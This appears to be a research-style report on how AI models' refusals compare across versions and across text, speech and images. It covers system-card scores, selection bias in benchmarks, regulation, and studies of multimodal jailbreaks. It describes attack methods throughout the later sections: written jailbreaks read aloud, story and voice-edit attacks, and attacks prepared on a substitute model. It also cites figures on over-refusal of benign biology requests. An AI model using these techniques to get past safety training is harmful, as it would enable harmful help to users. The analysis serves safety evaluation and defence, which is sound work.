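OpenAI also tests how its models handle self-harm in conversations with a simulated user, who responds to what the model writes. The share of acceptable replies in this test fell significantly, from 0.967 with the June version to 0.901 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its experiments with real users and released the model, saying it would investigate why the results differed. The test is deliberately difficult, so the two findings can both be right.

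The name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two models at that point. ChatGPT's ordinary chats used the August version, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, stayed on the July version. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, so the scores in the two tables are not comparable.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of the difficult text prompts. Image results generally improved, apart from a decline in the hate category that was not significant. OpenAI also says that Astra safely handled more of the harmful requests and was more helpful with legitimate ones, which it describes as a Pareto improvement.

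Biology is an exception. Astra gave safe replies to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a larger trade-off when it tested the models with their safeguards on. The refusal rate rose from 66.2% to 82.9% for requests that should be refused, and from 1.0% to 4.7% for benign ones. OpenAI suspects that some of the better jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may also come from a general tendency to refuse.

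### Prompts that the old version failed

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This makes the test sensitive to known weaknesses, but it also favours the new version over the old one, even if the two are equally safe.

Suppose each model has 200 weak spots among 1,000 harmful requests. It gives a harmful reply to each of those half the time and always replies safely to the other 800, so it is safe 90% of the time. The models share 100 weak spots, and the other 100 are different for each.

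A tester runs the old model once, gets about 100 harmful replies and keeps the requests that produced them as the test set. Both models sometimes fail about 50 of these requests, and only the old model sometimes fails the other 50. On a second run, the old model fails half of the test set and scores 50%. The new model fails about 25 requests, all among the 50 that both models sometimes fail, and scores 75%.

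| Requests in the test | Old model: safe replies | New model: safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that the old model failed | 50% | 75% |
| 100 that the new model failed | 75% | 50% |

The new model seems far safer only because the tester chose prompts by looking for the old model's mistakes. Looking for the new model's mistakes instead reverses the result. The size of the effect depends on how many weak spots the versions share, which OpenAI does not publish. If they shared all of them, both would score 50% and the comparison would be fair. The effect should also be smaller between two versions that both came out after the tester chose the prompts.

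This is a reason to treat gains and losses differently. A gain on prompts that the old version failed may be partly or wholly an artefact of the test, whereas a loss occurred even though the test favoured the new version.

Developers can avoid the problem by using prompts that nobody chose for difficulty. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of GPT-5.5 conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final reply for each conversation, and an automatic system checked the replies for policy violations. OpenAI ran the same procedure with GPT-5.5 and compared the results.

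This simulation predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with two statistically significant changes. Sexual content violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not adjust it for the number of categories. On the difficult prompts, however, the score for sexual content had improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948.

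In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only the last reply, so the earlier part of each conversation still reflected GPT-5.5's behaviour. OpenAI also excluded conversations with images or audio, so the simulation cannot show how an update affects refusal outside text.

### The replacement of Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison for speech. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, which can listen and respond continuously, to replace the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Paying users got GPT-Live-1 by default, and free users got the mini version.

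OpenAI compared each new voice model with its predecessor on two sets of prompts. The first set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the second, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies and turned them into speech. Each cell in the table shows the old model's score first, then its replacement's.

| Test | User recordings: full model | User recordings: mini | Synthetic speech: full model | Synthetic speech: mini |
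|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
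| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The largest gains on user recordings were for illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97 for the full model and from 0.60 to 0.94 for the mini version. OpenAI built this set around Advanced Voice Mode's failures, so selection probably explains part of the rise. In the invented example, selection alone produced a 25-point difference. Selection is less of a problem for the synthetic set because OpenAI wrote the prompts from its policies, although it concentrated on areas where it expected the old models to do badly. On that set, the full model improved even more on illicit behaviour and the mini version improved just as much, so a real gain is likely.

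By contrast, GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on user recordings. The fall was not statistically significant, but it occurred on prompts that favoured the new model. It also came after OpenAI's testers had prioritised emotional reliance and the company had concluded from later rounds of testing that the fixes were robust. On synthetic speech, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91, so a developer who tested only synthetic speech would have reported a clear improvement. OpenAI points out that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and include persistent attempts to steer the model.

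It is also unclear how much these tests measure the models' responses to audio. OpenAI says it transcribed the user recordings, generated the model's responses and then evaluated them, which leaves unclear whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts. In the test with synthetic speech, the model did receive audio. In both tests, the voice models could pass difficult work to OpenAI's other models, so the scores partly reflect those models' refusal training.

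The card has no score for harmless requests, so some of the gains could have come with more over-refusal. OpenAI also did not give the same prompts to a text model, although it had done so in an earlier comparison of text and audio for GPT-4o. The results are good evidence that the new voice models are safer than the old ones on most of these topics, but they do not show whether a spoken request gets the same response as a written one.

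### Late and missing documents

Some models have reached the public before any comparison was available. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics believed this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

When Google did publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the governance expert Kevin Bankston criticised it for leaving out key results, such as those from red-team tests. He told Fortune that Google might not have finished testing the model before releasing it, or might now be holding back results until a model was available to all its users, since it still called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview. In a May version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report only after the whole 2.5 series was generally available,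 by which time people who used the preview had already changed models.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. That is a better reason to skip reporting on dangerous new abilities, which a less capable model is unlikely to have, than on refusals, which can weaken in an update that adds no new abilities. A system card can also omit a variant of a model, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

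OpenAI now documents some fairly small updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, came 15 days after OpenAI added the two models to the Astra card, and it again includes tests with difficult text prompts, images and jailbreaks. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes the same kinds of test. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a further update to Luna and a card for GPT-Live-1.1, the next version of the voice model.

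California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less than this. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, a term the law does not define. The report, which can be a system card, must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

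Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update their safety report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting a model's systemic risks no longer holds. If their own change to the model is the cause, they must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. Neither the code nor the Act requires developers to compare refusals between versions for each type of harm or input. For example, if a voice update weakened a model's refusals of requests for gore, the developer would probably not have to report the change under either one.

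## How speech, images and video reach the model, and when refusal follows

A language model computes with vectors, so software has to turn a recording or picture into text or vectors before the model can respond to it. Developers do this in three main ways, and refusal can fail at a different point in each.

### One request, three designs

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to forge a prescription. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the question and a text model reads the transcript. If the transcript is accurate, the model gets the same words as if the person had typed them, so its refusal training on text applies directly. The developer can also run an ordinary text filter on the transcript. However, the model does not receive the speaker's tone, accent and pauses, or any background sounds. An assistant should perhaps answer a child differently from an adult,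 but a transcript rarely shows whether the speaker is a child.

Refusal can fail in this design if the recogniser mistranscribes the word that makes the request harmful. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives a harmless example in which "mountie" in a test question was transcribed as "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada. A similar mistake with "forge" could leave the text model with a question it has no reason to refuse.

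The second design has no separate transcript. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a projection layer, or projector, converts these into the same form as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them with any written text. Tone and accent can survive because no step converts the sound to text. But the model's written refusal training did not include the vectors that represent the spoken question about the prescription. Whether the model refuses depends on whether those vectors produce much the same internal activity as the written question.

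Images can take the same route through an image encoder and projector. Video usually arrives as sampled frames, so the model can miss anything that happens between them.

An omni-model often has the same parts and differs mainly in its training. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for Qwen2.5-Omni. Developers typically start by training the audio encoder and projector while keeping the language model fixed, so that sounds are mapped into the same space as written words. They then train the language model too, on a mixture of inputs. Spoken and written questions with the same meaning should then have similar representations, and the model can also relate what someone says to what a video shows at that moment. Refusal can still fail if the representations match poorly for some requests, or if the joint training weakens refusal, as further training did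 in the audio models described earlier.

| Design | What the language model receives | What it may lose | Where refusal can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded system | A transcript or caption | Tone, accent, layout, timing | An error removes the harmful part of the request |
| Added encoder and projector | Vectors made from sound or pictures | Detail that the encoder or projector compresses away | The vectors lead to activity unlike that of written requests |
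| Omni-model | Vectors from several kinds of input, after joint training | Detail that the encoders compress away | Some inputs match text poorly, or joint training has weakened refusal |

The equivalent of a cascade for pictures is to replace the image with a written caption. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that captions can lose colour, texture and the arrangement of objects. A caption might also describe a photographed request only as "a handwritten note", so the text model would have no request to refuse.

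Some models that take in sound directly divide it into discrete audio tokens, similar to words in a vocabulary, while others represent it as continuous vectors. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that discrete tokens may discard sounds that matter for safety, whereas continuous vectors preserve more detail but give attackers more to manipulate.

Some systems do not fit a single row of the table. DeSTA2.5, an open audio model, gives its language model both encoder output and a transcript, and OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models can pass difficult work to other models. Knowing that a product accepts speech is therefore not enough to predict where its refusals might fail.

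### Speech models that still rely on words

A model that takes in sound directly may still work much like a cascade. To test this, Billa took three open speech models, paired the Whisper speech recogniser with the language model each one uses, and compared the answers one by one. Using the same language model separates its effect from that of the audio design. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

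On a task of sorting news stories into four topics, Ultravox's answers agreed closely with those of its matching cascade (κ = 0.93). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on three tasks that should be answerable from the words alone.

Billa then examined the internal activity of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. In both, the words of the recording became partly readable in the later layers, although no speech recogniser had transcribed them. Erasing the activity that predicted those words reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing a random part of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on the news task by only 4 percentage points. The models also retained information about pitch and loudness, but Ultravox barely used it. Erasing that information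 reduced its accuracy at recognising emotions only from 40.8% to 37.7%. A design that preserves tone therefore does not ensure that tone affects the reply or the decision to refuse.

The study covered ordinary tasks, not refusal. Still, a model that behaves this much like a cascade should usually refuse a spoken request if its language model would refuse the transcript. This prediction is less reliable in noisy places. Under heavy background chatter, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy across the tasks that depend on words, while the models that take in sound directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks.

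### When a picture moves the representation

A model that refuses a written request may comply with the same request in a picture or recording because that form produces different activity inside the model. Most of the evidence for this comes from models that accept images.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, used 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a picture that a model doesn't need in order to answer. A judge model rated 61.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies unsafe when the question came with its picture, but only 1.9% when the question came alone. Replacing the picture with a caption gave 5.5%, so the information in the picture explains little of the rise. A blank image gave 56.9%, nearly as high as the original picture. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the blank image led to more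 unsafe replies than the original, at 38.5% against 31.8%.

The team compared the model's internal activity for these inputs and found that those with any image, even a blank one, formed a separate group from those with text alone. To test whether this shift caused the unsafe replies, they tried to reverse it. They measured the difference between the activity for the question alone, **h**ₜ, and for the question with a meaningless image, **h**꜀, and added it to the activity for the real picture, **h**ₒ:

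**h*** = **h**ₒ + α(**h**ₜ − **h**꜀),

where α sets the size of the correction. When they calculated the correction separately for each request, the unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. This is good evidence that the shift helped to cause the unsafe replies. It is less surprising for a blank image, because the formula with α = 1 then simply restores the activity for the text-only question.

Zou, Kang and colleagues examined which way images moved a model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests using that activity. In the middle layers, it was right about 90% of the time on text-only requests. When requests included images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The further an image pushed the activity in the "safe" direction, the more often the model gave a harmful reply.

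They then removed only the part of the shift that lay along that direction. If **m** is the activity with the image minus the activity with a caption in its place, and **s** is the arrow from unsafe to safe text requests, the corrected activity is

**x̂** = **x** − (**m** · **s** / ‖**s**‖²)**s**.

For requests about illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 10.2% in text and 70.3% when the key words appeared as writing inside an image. The correction reduced the rate for images with writing to 6.4%. But across all 13 subjects in the test, generated pictures without writing had a success rate of 45.4%, slightly below the 49.2% for text. These rates also come from phrase matching, so they may be too high.

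These experiments do not show whether any large change to a model's activity would have the same effect. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) checked this with random changes of equal size. It tested five models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral 12B, at three layers each. The table shows refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 63 harmful requests.

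| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Refused |
|---|---|
| Text only | 100% |
| With a jailbreak image | 15.9% |
| With the image, after subtracting the average image shift | 61.9% |
| With the image, after a random change of the same size | 15.9% |

The 100% is by design, because the team used only requests that the model refused in text. Although the average shift came from harmless images, subtracting it restored over half the lost refusals, while the random change restored none, as the last two rows show. Subtracting the shift clearly outperformed the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. Harmless and harmful images moved the activity in similar directions, which suggests that much of the shift comes from the presence of an image rather than its content.

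The size of the effect depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues searched for refusal phrases at the first step of the reply. When a language model judged the replies instead, it found refusals in 81% to 95% of cases with an image, and subtracting the shift raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points on average, compared with 41 by phrase matching. Many of the images may therefore have changed how a reply began without getting the model to give harmful help. Liu and colleagues also used a judge model and found most of LLaVA's replies unsafe, but they used different requests and a different rubric.

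The direction of the shift also varies with the model and the method of measurement. In Gemma 3, a newer model, D'Incà and colleagues found that activity for both safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal. After they subtracted the average activity for randomly coloured images, activity for unsafe images still pointed towards refusal, but activity for safe ones pointed towards acceptance. This need not contradict the work on LLaVA, because D'Incà and colleagues measured the activity for images directly, whereas Zou and colleagues measured how it differed from the activity for captions. In both studies, images added a large component to the activity that had little to do with danger and obscured the signal of danger. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports a similar drift away from refusal directions learned from text, and also found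 that correcting it restored the models' ability to detect harm.

### Written jailbreaks read aloud

Chen, Yu and colleagues argue that omni-models match speech to text so well that written jailbreaks also work when spoken, which looks like the opposite problem. They call this the alignment curse. Alignment here means the match between modalities, not the model's agreement with human values.

In a text-transferred audio attack, a speech synthesiser reads a written jailbreak aloud and the model receives the sound. One set of tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and five models: Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and a June 2025 preview of GPT-4o's audio version. Three automated methods wrote the jailbreaks. PAP makes a request more persuasive, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for strategies that work, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing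 a piece of code.

For comparison, the team also ran four attacks designed for audio. One spreads the request over a recorded dialogue, one (SSJ) spells out a harmful word letter by letter, one (VoiceJailbreak) tells a short story, and one changes the accent, speed or background noise. The table shows the average harm score across the five models on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Written | Spoken |
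|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Dialogue attack | – | 0.62 |
| SSJ | – | 0.62 |
| VoiceJailbreak | – | 0.24 |
| Edited speech | – | 0.23 |

All three written jailbreaks lost some of their effect when spoken but remained far more harmful than plain requests. On average, spoken PAP beat every attack designed for audio, and spoken AutoDAN-Turbo roughly equalled the best two. On InteractiveOmni, however, spoken PAP scored only 0.35, while the dialogue attack scored 0.69.

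The comparison with the two weakest audio attacks is also uneven. Those attacks had three or ten fixed variants of each request, whereas PAP could try up to 25 rewritten prompts and the other two written methods could refine theirs over 20 rounds. The extra attempts may explain part of the written methods' advantage. The dialogue attack and SSJ need written text alongside the sound, so they would not work on a device that accepts only speech.

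### What the bound permits

Chen, Yu and colleagues explain the transfer with a mathematical argument. Let *z* be the model's internal representation of an input, in a layer that speech and text share, and let *f*(*z*) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe reply. The overall probability of an unsafe reply to a set of written or spoken inputs is the average of *f*(*z*) over that set. Since *f*(*z*) lies between 0 and 1, the averages for text and speech can differ only as much as the two sets of representations do.

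The team measures that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, δ, of the spoken representations from the written ones. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

|P(unsafe, audio) − P(unsafe, text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

If δ is 0, speech and text produce unsafe replies equally often. If δ is 2 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the formula sets no useful limit, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The same proof works for any average score between 0 and 1, so it also applies to the harm scores. The next table applies it to those scores for the two models for which the team published δ for each attack.

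| Model and attack | δ | Largest gap allowed | Written score | Spoken score | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
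| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The bound applies to two gaps, and both fall within it. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, δ was large in the early layers and smaller in the middle and late ones. This fits the idea that the model first processes sound and text differently, then represents their meaning in a common form. In some layers, δ stayed below 2 when the team changed the voice's tone or speed, or the synthesiser.

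With ReNeLLM, the match can fail because its prompts rely on brackets, line breaks and other features of computer code, which a synthesiser may skip or read out as words. An instruction to complete a piece of code can then sound like a request to describe it. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o handled these prompts better, with spoken scores of 0.74 and 0.69, perhaps because they process speech better.

This loss of layout also limits the team's claim that a cascaded system is the extreme case, where δ is 0 and transfer is certain. The claim holds if the transcript is identical to the original text, but a speech recogniser cannot recover brackets that the synthesiser never pronounced, so a spoken ReNeLLM prompt could fail in a cascade too.

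The bound is a sufficient but not necessary condition for transfer. Spoken ReNeLLM still scored 0.36 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although δ was well above 2. δ also doesn't predict the size of the gap very well. ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo had almost the same gap on that model, although one had a δ 15 times the other's. On InteractiveOmni, the attack with the smallest δ had the largest gap.

The values of δ are also estimates. The researchers trained a classifier to tell spoken from written representations and averaged the logarithm of its odds on spoken examples. A δ of 0.02 corresponds to typical odds of about 1.02 to 1, which is almost guessing, and a δ of 3.33 to about 28 to 1. They first reduced each representation to 15 dimensions to make the estimate stable. That step can hide differences between speech and text but not create them, so the true δ may be higher, and the guarantee weaker, than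 the table suggests.

### Attacks made on another model

Many voice assistants accept only speech, so an attacker cannot refine a written prompt on them. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore used Qwen3-Omni as a substitute. They kept the jailbreaks that scored at least 0.75 on that model and tried them on the other four models, first in writing and then as speech.

| Attack | Written, average on the other four | Spoken, average on the other four | Spoken, GPT-4o audio |
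|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The two audio attacks that need no written text averaged 0.27 and 0.21 on the same four models. This comparison favours the transferred attacks, because the team had dropped the requests on which those attacks failed against Qwen3-Omni. But each method kept more than 70 prompts, so spoken PAP would still have averaged about 0.50 even if every dropped request had scored zero. An attacker with access only to a microphone could therefore use a different model to prepare an effective attack, at least against these models from 2024 and 2025.

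### Why refusals carry over too

The image studies and the alignment curse concern different degrees of matching. If speech or pictures lead to activity far from that of text, a model may not apply what it learned in writing, including its refusals. If they lead to nearly the same activity, it should treat both inputs alike, and then its refusals carry over together with its weaknesses. Nothing in the proof is specific to jailbreaks. If a model gives unsafe replies to a share ε of written requests, then

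P(unsafe, audio) ≤ ε + √(δ/2).

For plain harmful requests, the average harm score was 0.04 in writing and 0.05 in speech, so the models were almost as safe when they heard the request as when they read it. But the share of replies with no refusal phrase rose from 0.10 in writing to 0.26 in speech, with increases in all five models. Some of the additional replies without a refusal phrase may have been evasions, safe partial answers or responses to a misheard question.

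The bound is a weak safety guarantee. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.02, the smallest published δ, it would still allow unsafe replies to 14% of spoken requests. To guarantee that speech adds no more than 5 percentage points to the rate of unsafe replies, δ would have to be 0.005 or less. For plain requests, the paper reports only that δ can be below 2.

The same inequality implies that a model cannot behave very differently on inputs it represents almost identically, so the image studies also give a minimum for the shift δ. LLaVA's unsafe rate differed by 59.6 percentage points between text and images. If those rates are close to the true probabilities, δ was at least 2 × 0.596², or about 0.71.

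There is more direct evidence that spoken requests can trigger refusal learned in text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the place where refusal of speech depends on the model's activity. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusal by its first token:

G = log [P(refusal opening) / P(compliant opening)].

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, harmful spoken requests had an average G of 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opening. Removing the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in one middle layer of the language model lowered G by 7.10, to just below even odds. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector changed G by only 0.01. In all five models tested, the largest effects were in the middle or late layers of the language model, not where the sound entered it.

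They then calculated the direction from written requests and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. So in this model, refusing spoken requests depends on much the same internal feature as refusing written ones. That agrees with the image and video results of D'Incà and colleagues, described earlier.

Refusal still depends on the audio parts in Foo and Lee's study. Switching off the encoder's output lowered G by 4.7, because a model cannot refuse a request it has not received. The five models refused very different shares of the harmful recordings, from 60% for Voxtral to 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers excluded a sixth, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. Without refusal rates for the same requests in writing, these figures do not show how much less often each model refuses spoken requests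 than written ones.

The size of the main effect is uncertain too. Foo and Lee's harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones followed templates, so the direction partly reflected style. When the harmless requests were worded more naturally, removing the direction lowered G by only 1.79. Changing the first token also did not always change the reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

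Both audio studies used synthetic voices reading text word for word. This makes speech and text more likely to match closely than they would with people who hesitate, mumble or talk over each other. It also means the models might have refused by forming an internal transcript, as Billa's results suggest, without using anything specific to sound.

Finally, δ describes a set of requests as a whole, so it can be 0 even if individual requests are represented differently in speech and in writing. Suppose a spoken request about forgery produced the same representation as a written request about harassment, and the spoken harassment request produced the same representation as the written forgery request. The two sets of representations would be identical and δ would be 0, but a model that refused only one of the requests in writing would refuse the other in speech. A test therefore has to compare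 the replies to the written and spoken forms of each request, just as a test of two model versions has to compare their replies to each request.

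## Refusal of spoken and other audio requests

### The same request typed and spoken

The simplest way to test whether refusal carries over to audio is to give a model the same harmful requests as text and as synthesised speech, then compare its replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test of whether refusals carry over from text to speech. OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio with its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, and gave the recordings to GPT-4o. It then scored a transcript of each spoken reply with the classifier it already used for text.

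| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests that GPT-4o did not wrongly refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI concluded that its refusal training in text had carried over to audio. The totals support this, although they would be much the same if the model had refused some requests only in text and a similar number only in audio.

A test made this way covers only requests that a synthesiser can read well. Code, equations and text that depends on layout are hard to read aloud, so OpenAI left them out or rewrote them first. Synthetic speech also lacks the background noise, changes of tone and overlapping voices of real conversations. OpenAI's testers saw anecdotal signs that safety weakened with poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions. The speaker's voice seemed to matter less. OpenAI compared its three official voices with 27 others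 from many countries and found no overall difference in when GPT-4o refused.

Some requests, such as asking who is speaking, make sense only with a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o separately to refuse to identify people by voice, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The model still had to answer when the words revealed who was speaking, as in a famous quotation, and its accuracy on these requests rose from 70% to 83%. When asked about a speaker's traits, the model was supposed to refuse to guess intelligence but give a hedged answer about accent. It handled 60% of these questions correctly in the early version and 84% in the released one.

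### Results from twelve models

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared typed and spoken requests on many more models. Its collection has 245,355 recordings and 11,316 written prompts, but most of these are variants made for attacks. The plain test uses 246 harmful requests, which a Google synthesiser read in a neutral American voice. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

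| Model | Typed | Spoken | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 |
| DiVA | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
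| SALMONN | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 |
| Average | 17.0% | 21.5% | +4.5 |

Hardly any of these models had a rise in harmful replies close to the average of 4.5 points. Eight of the twelve gave harmful replies slightly more often in speech, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 refused much less often in speech, and without them the average rate of harmful replies would be lower for speech than for text. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to two requests in text and eight in speech. Even if no request got a harmful reply only in text, McNemar's statistic would be 4.2, just above the 3.84 needed for significance.

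For six of the models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-Omni, the researchers added one second of silence to the typed requests because they had to supply some audio. If silence weakens refusal as a blank image did for LLaVA, the typed rates for these models are too high and the real gaps are wider.

Peng and colleagues attribute the differences largely to architecture. They favour models that divide sound into discrete tokens and train on interleaved speech and text, citing GLM-4-Voice's small gap. But Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous vectors, has an even smaller gap, and SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which use discrete tokens, have large gaps. Other tables in the paper list a spoken rate of 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice, which would widen its gap to 7.7 points. The results are weak evidence that discrete tokens protect refusal, though they show that continuous vectors need not weaken it.

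The other large benchmark, *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), tests what happens when someone edits the sound of a spoken request. It contains 157,782 recordings made from 4,700 questions, of which 2,497 are explicitly harmful and 2,203 implicitly harmful. It has no typed condition, so it cannot measure the gap between typed and spoken requests. An attack counted as successful only if a classifier labelled the reply harmful and the reply had more than 50 words. For unedited recordings of the explicit questions, the success rate ranged from 0.7% for GPT-4o audio to 47.5% for BLSP, an open model. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 16.8%, more than double its rate in JALMBench, so the choice of questions and judge can affect the result more than whether a request is typed or spoken.

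### Classes of audio attack and their cost

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what they change. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, for example by adding a story. Acoustic attacks change how the speaker sounds, such as the accent or emotion. Signal attacks edit the recording itself, either with ordinary effects, such as added noise or a change in speed, or with noise computed to attack a particular model. Embedding attacks alter the audio tokens or encoder output inside the model.

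The team then compared five attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. An AI model rewrote each request once for the three semantic attacks. For the acoustic and signal attacks, the team created up to 20 versions of each recording and counted a success if any version worked. The last column shows the average time per request divided by the success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
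|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain spoken request) | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Request inside a story or role-play | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Voice changes, best of 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Signal edits, best of 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

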